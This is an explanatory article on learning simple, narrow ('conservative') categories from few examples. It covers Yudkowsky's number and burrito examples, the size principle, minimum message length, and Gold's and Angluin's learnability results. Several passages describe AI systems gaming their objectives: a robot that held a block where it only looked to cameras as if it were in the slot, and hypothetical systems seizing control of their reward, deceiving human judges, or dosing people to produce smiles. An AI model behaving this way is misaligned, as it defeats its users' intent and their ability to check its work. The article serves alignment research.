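# Learning a simple and narrow category from a few examples, and when its boundary is unsafe

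## What is a simple and narrow concept, and what is it meant to prevent?

Concept learning is the task of working out, from a few labelled cases, which things belong to a category. Many boundaries often fit the same cases, so the learner must choose between them on some other basis, usually simplicity. Around 2016, researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their users intend, suggested preferring a boundary that is both simple and narrow. They wanted it for systems that make things on request, where a misplaced boundary could lead the system to make something dangerous.

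Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, introduced the idea with an example about numbers in *Conservative concept boundary*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital. One person has a category of numbers in mind, and another, the learner, asks whether each of seven numbers belongs to it. The answer is yes for 3, 5, 13 and 19, and no for 4, 14 and 28. This gives the learner four positive examples, which are cases labelled as belonging to the category, and three negative examples, which are cases labelled as not belonging.

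### Four rules for seven numbers

A rule is one possible way to decide which things belong to a category. Learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from examples, calls it a hypothesis. A rule is consistent if it agrees with every label seen so far. Yudkowsky lists four consistent rules, and the table shows how many of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 each one includes.

| Rule | Numbers admitted, 1 to 100 | New numbers among them |
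|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 50 | 46 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 7, 9, 11, 15, 17 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | 7, 11, 17 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | none |

Above 100, "all odd numbers" goes on admitting numbers without limit, while the other rules admit nothing more.

A simple rule has a short description in the learner's own vocabulary. A narrow rule covers little of the space of possible things. These properties are distinct, but they are easy to confuse because the rules in the table grow narrower and, by Yudkowsky's reckoning, more complicated from top to bottom. A fifth rule, "every number except 4, 14 and 28", fits all seven labels and is broad, admitting 97 of the first 100 numbers. It is not simple, because it is a list of exceptions that gets longer with every negative example. A few extra words can also make a rule much narrower. "All odd numbers" admits 50 of the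 first 100 numbers, while "odd numbers from 3 to 19" admits 9.

Which description is shortest depends on the learner's vocabulary. A learner with no word for "prime" would have to define divisibility, and a list of the four numbers might then be shorter. The list loses this advantage as examples accumulate. Forty positive examples make it ten times as long, while a rule of the form "odd numbers from here to there" still needs only two endpoints.

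*Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) calls the set of all consistent rules by its standard name, the version space, and describes its two extremes. The most pessimistic rule includes only the positive examples seen so far, and the most optimistic one excludes only the negative examples. If any set of numbers from 1 to 100 may count as a rule, the pessimistic extreme is Yudkowsky's list and the optimistic one is "every number except 4, 14 and 28". Seven of the numbers have labels, and a rule can include or exclude each of the other 93, so there are 2⁹³ consistent rules, or roughly a 1 followed by 28 zeros.

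A conservative concept is a simple, narrow rule that is still broad enough to admit new instances. For the seven numbers, Yudkowsky offers "odd numbers from 3 to 19", with the primes as a slightly more complicated and even more conservative alternative. This definition doesn't settle how much longer a rule may be in exchange for being narrower. The size principle gives a partial answer. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (2025) explains that if someone draws the examples at random from the category, narrower consistent rules become exponentially more probable relative to broader ones with each example. In Yudkowsky's set-up the questioner picks the numbers, so the principle does not apply directly. People do seem to lean towards narrower rules. In one item that *CogGym* (2026) reproduces, only 18 percent of the eleven participants who had seen 15, 39 and 35 thought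 41 was likely to belong too, whereas three leading language models accepted it in every run because it is odd.

Learning theorists use the word "conservative" more strictly. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) defines a conservative classifier as the smallest concept consistent with the training data. This suits settings where no false positive, meaning a thing the rule admits although it does not belong, is acceptable. If every set of numbers is an allowed rule, the smallest consistent one is the useless list of the positive examples themselves. If the only allowed rules have the form "odd numbers from here to there", it is "odd numbers from 3 to 19". The smallest concept therefore includes new cases only as far as the allowed rules force it to, and Yudkowsky's demand for simplicity plays the same role as restricting the rules.

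Readers of the Arbital page asked whether the idea was just a simple classifier that avoids false positives. Yudkowsky resisted this summary because every classifier is in some sense supposed to avoid false positives, and the hard part is saying how, given examples that may be ambiguous in ways the people supplying them don't know about. The number example supports his point. All four rules classify the seven labelled numbers correctly, and the false positives that matter are among the unlabelled numbers, so no penalty for false positives on the labelled ones can separate the rules.

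Some of those are edge cases, which satisfy the learned rule but differ from all the examples in some other respect. Yudkowsky's are −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹. Both are odd, but unlike 3 or 19, one is negative and the other has 954 digits. A near miss is a negative example that differs from the positive ones in only one or a few respects. If the answer for 9 had been no, it would have been a near miss, since 9 is odd and in the right range but not prime. That answer would have ruled out "odd numbers from 3 to 19" but not the primes. The negative examples that were given, 4, 14 and 28, rule out none of the four.

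### The sixth burrito

Yudkowsky had in mind a Task AGI, an artificial general intelligence that carries out limited jobs its users set. In the standard example, the users show the system five burritos and five other things, then ask it to make a sixth burrito, which must be a real burrito rather than a lookalike and safe for a person to eat. The system is a far more capable engineer than a present-day kitchen robot. In *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, a post online by July 2015, it has a nanofactory, and its training data are files giving the position of every atom in each burrito.

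Suppose the system takes the simplest rule that separates the burritos from the other examples, then makes whatever fits that rule best. The rule might require little more than the right shape and a composition of mostly carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. Botulinum toxin is made of much the same elements, so if none of the five negative examples was poisoned, the system can match every label without the longer rule needed to exclude poison.

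The exact list fails in the opposite way. A rule that allows "only these five molecular configurations" excludes any poison not already in the five example burritos, but it also excludes every new burrito. As a commenter on the 2015 post pointed out, the feasible set, meaning the things a system can actually make, is unlikely to contain an exact duplicate of any example. Duplicating a burrito atom by atom would also require nanotechnology, and the users would much rather the system used only farming and cooking.

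Accepting anything sufficiently close to one of the five would let in mostly toxic things. The same commenter points out that of all the arrangements of atoms closer to the first burrito than any of the other four is, the vast majority would be toxic. Edible burritos occupy only a thin, twisted region in the space of atomic arrangements. Narrowness therefore has to be defined in terms that track what makes something a burrito, such as its ingredients, which is why the rule should be simple as well as narrow.

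The middle course is therefore to look for a fairly simple rule that includes all five burritos and as little else as possible, while still allowing a sixth that is not molecularly identical to any of them. The advantage is that people don't have to foresee as many dangers. Under the simplest-rule approach, somebody has to think of each way a burrito could be harmful and supply a negative example of it. The conservative approach replaces much of that work with reliance on the positive examples, which only need to be free of poison and other defects, as ordinary burritos are.

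Yudkowsky also wants the boundary drawn around the objects that caused the images, not the images themselves, because two burritos can look identical to a camera when only one is poisoned. In the discussion under Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, a commenter relays a similar problem from the roboticist Chelsea Finn. Her team had trained a robot to recognise success at a task, which the commenter recalled as putting a block in a slot, and then to produce it. The robot held the block far from the slot, in a position where it looked to the cameras as if it were inside. Even a narrow rule about camera images could have counted that position as success. Adding data on the positions of the robot's joints apparently fixed the problem.

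### From smiling faces to screwdrivers

The worry predates the burrito example. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed that relatively simple machines should first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into much more intelligent machines as their basic values. He preferred this to a code of laws because he feared that a super-intelligent machine would search its laws for loopholes, as a lawyer might.

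Yudkowsky objected that a learned category has loopholes too. On a mailing list in May 2003, he argued that quintillions of tiny manufactured mannequins would satisfy Hibbard's criterion. Hibbard (2003) answered that a truly intelligent system would build a model of the world in which happiness goes with family life, food, shelter, freedom and friends, and would act on that model. By 2006 Yudkowsky's example had changed to molecular pictures of smiley faces covering the galaxy. In a reply of June 2006, Hibbard objected that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that such pictures would not fool it. He added that he had since moved on to recognisers that keep learning from people's agreement.

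Yudkowsky (2008) responded with a toy data set in *Magical Categories*. The positive examples are three smiles, and the negative ones are frowns, cats, a boat and a car. The system later has to classify new cases, including a fourth smile and two molecular smiley faces. One rule admits the fourth smile but rejects the molecular faces, and another admits all three. Both rules fit every original label, so which one the system adopts depends on how it generalises.

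A superintelligence could surely tell a molecule from a face, as Hibbard said, but that ability does not determine whether it would put them in the same category. In Yudkowsky's example, someone sorting artworks would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling while knowing that she is paint. Accuracy in training does not help much either. The 2015 post *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* connects the objection to the standard assumption that new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. The usual guarantee that a rule will keep doing well depends on that assumption, and molecular smiley faces violate it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) still uses the example, with an AI that fills the universe with smileys, to illustrate a badly chosen measure of success.

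On the Arbital page, Yudkowsky applies the conservative remedy to this case. A simple and narrow rule learned from smiling faces might admit only smiles on actual people who feel pleasure, which would exclude the molecular faces. The resulting goal is still not obviously good, since by his account a system pursuing it might produce the smiles by giving people heroin, even if it kept to familiar methods.

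Later in 2016, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a formal research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, included the idea as the fifth of its eight topics, under the name "conservative concepts". In its example, a system receives detailed 3D scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then has to make a fairly average screwdriver. Even with twenty thousand examples instead of ten, the system can still learn a concept that is too broad or too narrow. The simplest description of a screwdriver may well include an extremely tiny one, which may be cheaper and easier to produce. A perfectly minimal concept would cover only the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers, and because the system can't reproduce any of them to the precision of the scan, it might report that it cannot make a screwdriver at all.

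Taylor and colleagues had no definition that picks out the right concept in between. They were unsure what a reasonable conservative concept would be, or whether such concepts are a natural kind (a real grouping, not just a label for certain human intuitions).

### One component among several

Yudkowsky wrote that conservative concepts "might serve as one component among others", and nobody in this history offered them as a solution to alignment. He also wrote that a system which grants wishes through normal instances of the goal is closer to being safe but hardly safe. Arbital's list of open problems includes conservative concepts alongside three other problems for the same kind of system: limiting the size of its effects on the world, detecting when examples leave the intended category ambiguous, and getting it to stop once a task is done well enough. The 2016 agenda includes versions of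 those three.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that the problem needed separate work. In the comment *To me, the most natural way*, Christiano (2016) suggested that the system keep a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and make the thing most likely to be one. Yudkowsky was not sure this was equivalent to learning a simple and narrow concept. If the positive examples are fresh burritos and the negative ones stale, a system maximising that probability might remove every trace of staleness and then keep changing the burrito in the same direction until a person would no longer recognise it as fresh.

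Three days later, Christiano said he felt hopeless about getting a system to extend "burrito" to new cases as its users intended if no procedure could check the result. But if a judging procedure could identify a burrito given enough time, he argued, a system rewarded by it would already have reason to make things that are definitely burritos, and ordinary learning should find the conservative concept without extra help. Yudkowsky asked what would stop such a system from seizing control of the reward or using a poison the judge's builders had never heard of. Christiano replied that the judge probably needs to be only modestly more powerful than the burrito-maker, which is feasible because it would check perhaps one case in a hundred and could use fifty times the resources on each. He was not certain of this, and said the biggest open problem for his own approach was finding a strategy that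 lets the judge win.

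## How does a learner weigh simplicity against narrowness?

A learner that prefers rules that are both simple and narrow must decide how much extra description a given gain in narrowness is worth. Bayesian statistics provides a way to decide. A Bayesian learner gives each candidate rule a prior probability, its credibility before any examples arrive, which takes the rule's simplicity into account. It then multiplies each prior by a likelihood, the probability of getting these particular examples if the rule were right, which takes narrowness into account. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the posterior probability, the rule's credibility after the examples.

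### Why random examples favour narrow rules

The likelihood depends on how the examples were chosen. In *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning* (1998), the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum assumed that they are a random sample from the category itself. If a rule admits |h| things, each equally likely to be drawn, the probability of drawing any particular one is 1/|h|. The probabilities of n independent draws multiply, so the likelihood is (1/|h|)ⁿ if the rule admits all n examples and zero if it excludes any. A rule that admits a negative example also has a likelihood of zero.

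Under the size principle, when two rules both fit n examples, the ratio of their likelihoods is the inverse ratio of their sizes, raised to the power n. A rule half the size of its rival has 2 times its rival's likelihood after one example, 4 times after two and 1,024 times after ten. Murphy (2006), in *Bayesian concept learning*, illustrates this with the numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64, which fit both "even numbers" and "powers of two". It would be a suspicious coincidence for four random even numbers all to be powers of two. Murphy counts fifty even numbers up to 100 and six powers of two, so the likelihoods are (1/50)⁴ and (1/6)⁴, a ratio of almost 5,000 to one in favor of "powers of two".

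If the categories differ more in size, two examples are enough. *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* considers a property that a dog and a wolf share, and compares the guess that only canines have it with the guess that all mammals do. There are 36 species of canine and about 5,000 of mammal, so a random draw of those two animals is nearly 20,000 times more probable if the property belongs only to canines.

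On likelihood alone, the best rule is always the smallest one that fits the examples. For Murphy's four numbers, "powers of two except 32" beats "powers of two" because it has five members instead of six. The exception raises the likelihood by a factor of (6/5)⁴, or about two, so a prior that favors the simpler rule by more than that outweighs it. If singling out one number in a hundred lowers the prior probability by a factor of 100, the rule with the exception becomes more probable only after 26 examples without a 32, when it would be reasonable to suspect that 32 is excluded.

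### The trade-off in bits

Suppose the prior halves with every extra bit of description, so that a rule L bits long has a prior proportional to 2⁻ᴸ. The posterior is then proportional to 2⁻ᴸ × (1/|h|)ⁿ. Taking logarithms to base 2 and reversing the sign turns the product into a sum:

total = L + n × log₂|h|

The rule with the smallest total is the most probable, and each bit of difference doubles the odds in its favor. The total is also roughly the length of a message described by Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025) in *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length*, in which a sender first states a rule and then communicates the examples to someone who now knows it. A broad rule may be short to state, but each example then takes more bits to specify because the rule allows more possibilities.

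To apply this to the seven labelled numbers, we need a description length for each rule, and the lengths used here are only illustrative. "All numbers" takes 1 bit, "odd" 3 bits and "prime" 5 bits. There are 5,050 possible ranges between 1 and 100, so restricting a rule to one of them adds log₂ 5,050, or 12.3 bits. A bare list of k numbers takes log₂ of the number of such lists, which is 21.9 bits for four numbers and 30.2 for six. On the four positive examples 3, 5, 13 and 19, "all odd numbers" therefore takes 3 bits for the rule plus 5.64 for each example, or 25.6 bits in total. The last column adds 7 and 11 as positive examples.

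| Rule | Description, bits | Size | Total, 4 examples | Total, 6 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 3.0 | 50 | **25.6** | 36.9 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 15.3 | 9 | 28.0 | 34.3 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 17.3 | 7 | 28.5 | **34.1** |
| Only the numbers seen | 21.9, then 30.2 | 4, then 6 | 29.9 | 45.7 |

With four examples, the broadest rule has the lowest total and is about five times as probable as "odd numbers from 3 to 19". With six, both rules that stop at 19 have lower totals than the broadest rule. Specifying the range adds 12.3 bits once and removes 2.5 bits for every example, so it reduces the total from the fifth example onward. The list never has the lowest total, because its description grows with each new number. A learner that follows this formula therefore eventually gives up the broad rule for a narrower one, but doesn't resort to memorising the examples.

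The rule "all prime numbers" also fits every label, and it admits 25 numbers up to 100. If the rule takes 5 bits to state, its total is lower than that of any rule in the table, at 23.6 bits after four examples and 32.9 after six. At the seventh example, "primes from 3 to 19" has the lower total, 37.0 bits compared with 37.5. More examples from the same narrow range eventually favour a narrow rule, but how many it takes depends on the other rules considered and the number of bits assigned to each word.

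Those lengths in bits are not very different from ones that researchers have used. In the prior that Murphy describes for Tenenbaum's number experiments, 40 arithmetical rules share two thirds of the probability and the 5,050 ranges share the remaining third, which gives 5.9 bits for each arithmetical rule and 13.9 for each range. Tenenbaum chose the two-thirds weight by hand. Sharma and colleagues instead compute the length of a term from how common it is in the learner's background knowledge. In their example, 4 of 16 stored facts use the word "prime", so its length is log₂(16/4), or 2 bits.

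A learner doesn't have to commit to the most probable rule. Tenenbaum's model calculates the chance that a new case belongs by adding up the posterior probabilities of all the rules that include it. If the four rules in the table were the only candidates, then after four examples 7 would have a 96 percent chance of belonging, 9 would have 87 percent and 51 would have 73 percent. After six examples, the chance for 51 drops to 7 percent. Even while the broad rule is the most probable, the most likely new members are those that the narrow rules also include.

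This gives some support to Christiano's proposal to make whatever is most probably a burrito. Yudkowsky granted that a mixture of rules might behave conservatively, for instance if one rule excluded anything too fresh. But he worried that a system might model how people classify burritos and then build a strange object whose appearance made them certain it was a burrito. Averaging over rules doesn't help if the most credible rule is "whatever people will call a burrito".

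### When the learner chooses what to ask

The size term applies only if the examples are drawn from the category. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, imagines a world with twenty kinds of vertebrate, five of them mammals. A scientist wants to know whether all twenty have some property or only the mammals do. In one version, the animals with the property are gathered in a room, and the scientist sees one of them at random, a lion. The chance of seeing a lion is 1 in 5 if only mammals have the property and 1 in 20 if all the animals do, so the lion favours the narrower rule by four to one.

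In the other version, the scientist picks an animal at random from all twenty, gets the lion and tests it. The chance of picking the lion is the same under both rules, and both rules imply that the test will be positive, so the result doesn't change the odds. Psychologists call the first arrangement strong sampling and the second weak sampling.

Yudkowsky's number game uses weak sampling, because the learner asks about numbers and is told yes or no. The total is therefore just L, the description length. "All odd numbers" has the lowest total, 3 bits, and keeps it however many yes answers the learner gets for numbers between 3 and 19. Only a "no" for some odd number can rule it out. Under this scoring, the seven answers give the learner no reason to prefer a narrow rule, so any such preference must come from its designers.

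Averaging over the rules does not fix this. Murphy reuses the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 with three candidate rules of equal prior probability: powers of two, even numbers, and all numbers below 100. Without the size term, each rule keeps a third of the probability, so 88 has a two-thirds chance of belonging and 87 has a one-third chance. Seeing more powers of two would not change either figure.

Ordinary classifiers are often in the same position. *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning* uses logistic regression, a standard method for predicting labels, as its example of a weak-sampling learner. A model that estimates the distribution the examples come from gives a sentence a probability near zero if nothing like it ever turns up, but a model that learns only from the labels does not. Such a model would learn nothing from the fact that none of the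 five burritos contained botulinum toxin.

Real examples rarely fit either kind cleanly. *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization* (Navarro, Dry and Lee, 2012) gives the example of someone learning how strong beer is from two bottles of Victoria Bitter, a Tooheys New and a Coopers Pale Ale, all about 4.5 percent alcohol. If these were four random draws, they would be strong evidence that every beer lies between 4 and 5 percent, a range that excludes Duvel, a Belgian beer with 8.5 percent. But they are weaker evidence than that, because all three brands are Australian, the same pubs tend to serve them, and the second Victoria Bitter adds nothing to the first.

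Navarro and colleagues assume that each example is drawn from the category with probability θ and is otherwise uninformative. The likelihood of one example becomes (1 − θ)/|X| + θ/|h|, where |X| is the number of things in the whole space and |h| is the number in the candidate category. This is the size principle when θ is 1, and the size term vanishes when θ is 0. In the number game with random positive examples, setting θ to one third reduces the saving for the range "3 to 19" from 2.5 bits per example to 1.7. It then takes eight examples instead of five to offset the range's extra complexity. For any θ above zero, enough examples will offset it.

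People can also choose examples in order to teach. *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* (2025) compares strong sampling with a model in which teachers choose examples by reasoning about what a learner will conclude from them. Users who show a machine five burritos might choose them this way, or they might use whichever burritos were easiest to get.

### How people draw the boundary

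Tenenbaum tested the size principle on people with a task about health. Each dot on a screen stood for a healthy combination of insulin and cholesterol levels. Tenenbaum told the subjects that the dots were random examples from some rectangle of healthy levels and asked them to guess the rectangle. He varied the number of dots from 2 to 50, and their horizontal and vertical spread from 0.25 to 8 units in a window 24 units wide. Each of these three variables had six settings, which made 216 trials, and six people completed all of them.

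Three models make different predictions about how far beyond the dots people should extend the rectangle:

- The smallest-rectangle rule, which Tenenbaum calls MIN, stops exactly at the outermost dots every time.
- The Bayesian model without the size term, "weak Bayes", adds the same margin whatever the dots look like.
- In the full model the margin grows with the spread of the dots and shrinks as their number rises.

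The third prediction can be made exact. If the learner has no prior expectation about the rectangle's scale, and the dots span a distance r in one direction, a new point at distance d beyond the last dot belongs to the category with probability (r/(r + d))ⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of dots. This probability falls to one half at a distance of r with two dots, 0.41r with three, and 0.014r with fifty. The full model therefore generalizes almost as broadly as the model without a size term when there are few dots, and almost as narrowly as MIN when there are many.

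The six people followed this pattern. Their margins widened as the dots spread out and narrowed as the number of dots grew, and spread had less effect when there were more dots. Neither of the other models can produce this pattern. The formula above missed one detail, a curve in the responses when there were few dots. A version that expected rectangles of a typical size, set at 5 units, fitted very well.

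Tenenbaum tested only six people, and he had told them that the dots were random. Navarro and colleagues did not tell their 22 students that the examples were random. In one of three stories, the students saw a few temperatures at which a bacterium was known to survive and judged whether it could survive at others. As more examples arrived within the same limits, the students' estimates for cases outside those limits fell by an average of only 2.3 percentage points. Individuals differed a great deal. In two of the stories, most people's answers implied a low θ, while in the third they split between low and high values.

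Fernbach found a weak effect even when participants were told explicitly how the examples were sampled. Participants compared two arguments that raccoons have a certain property. One cited only lions as having it, and the other cited lions, house cats and tigers. Under strong sampling, the extra cats should weaken the argument, because they suggest that only cats have the property. Fernbach told 14 of the 41 participants that the facts came from random pages in a book's section on animals with the property. They judged the single-animal argument stronger 30 percent of the time and the three-animal argument stronger 43 percent of the time. The three-animal figure was 73 percent among participants who were told that the researchers had picked animals and then checked them for the property. People took some account of how the examples were chosen, but most did not follow the size principle.

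Word learning gives a clearer result. *Sampling assumptions* describes an experiment by Fei Xu and Tenenbaum in which learners saw three blue circles called "wugs". For some learners, a knowledgeable teacher picked all three circles. For others, the teacher picked one and a child picked the other two. Learners tended to apply the word to a narrower category when the teacher had picked all three.

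### Why a penalty on false positives is not enough

One reader of the Arbital page wrote down the idea of a simple classifier that avoids false positives as a formula to minimise:

loss = 100(1 − λ) × false-positive rate + (1 − λ) × false-negative rate + λ × complexity

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much simplicity counts, and the factor of 100 makes wrongly admitting something a hundred times worse than wrongly rejecting it. All four number rules fit every label, so only the complexity term is left, and "all odd numbers" has the lowest loss. Raising the factor from 100 to a million would not change this result, because the factor is multiplied by zero.

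Sharma and colleagues compared their message-length measure with an earlier one that adds up the length of a rule, its false positives and its false negatives. When all the examples are positive, the earlier measure favours the rule that admits everything, because that rule makes no errors and could hardly be shorter. The message-length measure counts how many things a rule admits, so it penalises that rule heavily. On training sets of 20 and 50 examples with varying shares of positives, the message-length measure gave more accurate rules in all twelve conditions, and the difference was significant in eleven. With a more practical search method, the average gain on purely positive data was 9.2 percentage points. The two measures did not differ significantly on the standard sets of examples, most of which were balanced or fairly large.

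A false-positive penalty affects which rule the learner picks when no available rule fits the labels perfectly, because the learner must then choose which mistakes to make. The penalty can also replace a size term if it covers unlabelled cases as well. Muggleton's *Learning from Positive Data* (1996) describes Progol, a program that estimates how broad a rule is by generating random items from the whole domain and counting how many the rule admits. Treating each admitted item as a provisional false positive and penalising the total would push the learner towards narrow rules.

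Yudkowsky proposed that when examples are ambiguous, the system should stay very close to the positive ones instead of looking for the simplest way to sort them all. That is a reason to include a size term even when the examples aren't random draws. A learner that wrongly assumes random draws will tend to learn too narrow a rule and reject some good burritos, while one that wrongly ignores size may accept a poisoned one.

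### What counts as size

So far, a rule's size has been how many whole numbers up to 100 it includes, and the result depends on that limit. If the numbers run to a million, "all odd numbers" includes 500,000 and its total on the original four examples rises to 78.7 bits. Specifying a range now takes 38.9 bits, because there are many more ranges to choose from, but "odd numbers from 3 to 19" totals only 54.5 bits. The same four examples that favoured the broad rule now favour the narrow one by 24 bits, or about 19 million to one.

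In Muggleton's version of the trade-off, the size of a rule depends on an explicit choice of distribution over everything that could turn up. The size is the total probability of the things the rule admits under that distribution. In one of Muggleton's tests, the program had to learn a small English grammar from example sentences, and only about 4 in 10,000 randomly generated word strings were grammatical. Under that distribution, each example would count for 11.3 bits against the rule that every string is a sentence. Muggleton adjusted the distribution so that half the strings were grammatical, which reduced this to 1 bit even though the grammar and the form of the sentences stayed the same.

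For physical objects, the way a category's size is measured can make the learned category less safe. Jessica Taylor raised this problem in 2015 in *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, after considering a search for a simple set of good burritos from which the training burritos could be uniform random draws. Taylor thought this sampling assumption was much too strong. It would also favour low-entropy burritos, whose atoms can be arranged in comparatively few ways. A warm, soft burrito corresponds to far more atomic arrangements than a frozen crystalline one. If size is a count of arrangements, a rule can include a whole region of crystalline burritos with almost no increase in size. Asked about a related proposal to prefer burritos with low information content, Taylor replied that under almost any distribution these would be "small, cold, crystalline ones".

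Taylor also considered drawing examples from the universal prior, which gives more weight to objects with shorter computer descriptions, instead of drawing them uniformly. A simple crystal then adds more to a rule's size than a complicated burrito does, which removes the bias. The sampling assumption is still too strong, and Taylor did not expect reasonable results.

Measuring size by what ordinary kitchens produce would also remove the crystals' advantage, since warm burritos would make up nearly all of the total. But kitchens almost never produce burritos laced with botulinum toxin, so a rule that admits them would be barely larger than one that doesn't, and the size term would give the learner almost no reason to exclude them.

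## Why are negative examples needed, and which ones help?

The size principle makes a broad rule less probable with each positive example, but it never eliminates the rule, and it works only if the examples are drawn at random from the category. Without that assumption, a learner can only check whether each rule agrees with the labels. A positive example eliminates any rule that excludes it. But a rule that includes the whole category and more agrees with every positive example, so only a negative example can eliminate it.

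*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) uses two candidate rules to show that no fixed number of positive examples is always enough to identify a category. The category is either all strings of letters or only the strings of even length. If someone claims that a thousand positive examples are always enough to tell which, an opponent can show the learner a thousand strings of even length and ask for its answer. Both answers fit the examples, so whichever one the learner gives, the opponent can declare that the category was the other. The same trick works with a million examples.

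The learner can still get the right answer eventually by guessing "even length" and switching to "all strings" if an odd-length string turns up, though it may never know that its guess is now correct. If it could ask about one odd-length string, the reply would settle the question at once.

### Gold's theorem

In 1967 E. Mark Gold, who was interested in how children learn to speak, asked when a learner can eventually identify a language from examples. He defined a language as a set of strings, so his results apply to any category whose members can be written down. The learner has a list of candidate languages. An adversary chooses one and shows the learner its members one at a time, in any order, but must eventually show every member. After each example the learner guesses a language from the list, and nobody tells it whether it is right. The learner succeeds if its guess eventually becomes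 correct and stays correct, whichever language and order the adversary chooses.

Gold proved that for some quite simple lists no learner can do this. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show why with arithmetic progressions, which are sequences of evenly spaced integers. Their list includes progressions that run upward from a starting number and progressions that run without end in both directions. The proof needs only those with a spacing of one: "all integers from −1 upward", "all integers from −2 upward" and so on, together with "all integers". Suppose some learner could succeed with every one of these. The adversary then proceeds as follows:

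1. It shows 0, then −1, then 1, 2, 3 and so on upward. If it went on like this forever, it would show exactly the integers from −1 upward, so at some point the learner has to guess that language.
2. As soon as the learner does, the adversary shows −2 and then resumes counting upward from where it stopped. By the same reasoning, the learner must at some point guess "from −2 upward".
3. The adversary then shows −3, and continues in this way without end.

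Every integer eventually appears, so the correct answer is "all integers". But the learner keeps returning to guesses that have a lowest number, so it never settles on that answer. Therefore, no learner can succeed with the whole list.

A preference for narrow rules does not get around this. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, stresses that the theorem covers every way of turning examples into guesses. One of Johnson's examples is a learner that switches to another language if the next thousand sentences include none that its current guess allows and the other language does not. The preference can, however, change the kind of mistake a learner makes. In the proof above, a learner that always guesses "from the smallest number shown, upward" never admits a non-member. It fails only when the answer is "all integers", because all its guesses are then too narrow. That failure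 matters less to someone who just wants new members.

Johnson also corrects the common misreading that the theorem is about languages too complicated to learn. Any single language is learnable, because a learner that always names it will be right. An infinite list of languages is also easy if no two share a string, since the first example identifies the language. The difficulty arises when the list includes an endless series of languages, each contained in the next, plus the union of them all. Another of Gold's examples, which Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) include in their survey, *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, is the class of all finite languages. A learner can identify every language in this class by guessing the set of strings it has seen so far, but if the class also includes a single infinite language, no learner can identify them all.

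In 1980 Dana Angluin found the exact condition for success from positive examples. Each language on the list needs a "tell-tale" set, a finite set of its members that no smaller candidate inside that language fully contains (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*). Once the learner has seen this set, it can guess the language knowing that no narrower candidate within it fits the examples. For "all strings", one string of odd length is enough. "All integers" has no tell-tale set, because any finite set of integers has a smallest member, and the progression that starts there contains the whole set.

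In Yudkowsky's number game, whether this condition holds depends on which rules are candidates. For "odd numbers from 3 to 19", the numbers 3 and 19 form a tell-tale set, since any range that includes both includes every odd number between them. If ranges of this kind are the only candidates, positive examples are enough, even when there are infinitely many ranges. Adding the rule "all odd numbers" breaks the condition, because every finite set of odd numbers fits inside some range. A learner that has to be a computer program also needs access to the tell-tale sets, a requirement that *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) attributes to Angluin.

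### What labels on non-members add

Gold also considered a learner that eventually sees every string, member or not, with the correct label. Such a learner can succeed whenever the candidates can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. It guesses the first candidate that fits all the labels so far. Each wrong candidate ahead of the correct one mislabels at least one string, and the learner moves on once it sees that string's correct label. Only finitely many candidates come before the correct one, so the learner eventually reaches it, and no later label will rule it out. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that with positive examples alone, this method gets stuck at the first candidate that is too broad.

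Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, apply the same distinction to a program that checks whether a language model ever produces a false statement. The checker sees true statements, one after another. They prove that it can succeed exactly when it could identify the set of true statements from these examples, so Angluin's condition applies again. If the checker also sees the false statements, labelled as false, it can succeed for every countable collection of candidate sets.

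In the second case, Karbasi and colleagues' checker raises the alarm if the model can produce any statement that has already appeared with the label "false". If the model can produce a falsehood, that falsehood will eventually appear, and from then on the checker is right. The checker doesn't generalise from one falsehood to another. For a burrito-maker, this would mean waiting until every possible poisoned burrito had turned up with a label. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples reliable detection would take.

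### One poison at a time

Users who can show only a few negative examples depend on the learner to generalise from them, and a learner that prefers the simplest rule generalises as little as it can. In Yudkowsky's burrito example, a learner shown a burrito poisoned with botulinum toxin may add only "no botulinum toxin" to its rule. A burrito containing ricin, a poison from castor beans, still fits that rule. If the users show it that one as well, it may still accept a burrito containing iodine-131, which is radioactive.

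If each of d hazards needs its own exception, and the learner always adds the shortest exceptions that fit the labels, then covering all the hazards takes at least d negative examples. Each negative example forces the learner to add at most one exception, because excluding any one of a burrito's hazards is enough to reject it. For exactly d examples to be enough, the users have to put a single hazard in each burrito, and a different one every time. A burrito laced with all three poisons would be a poor example, because the learner could add whichever exception was shortest and go on accepting the other two poisons.

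Having too few examples is the smaller part of the problem, because no number of poisoned burritos will cover a poison that nobody has considered.

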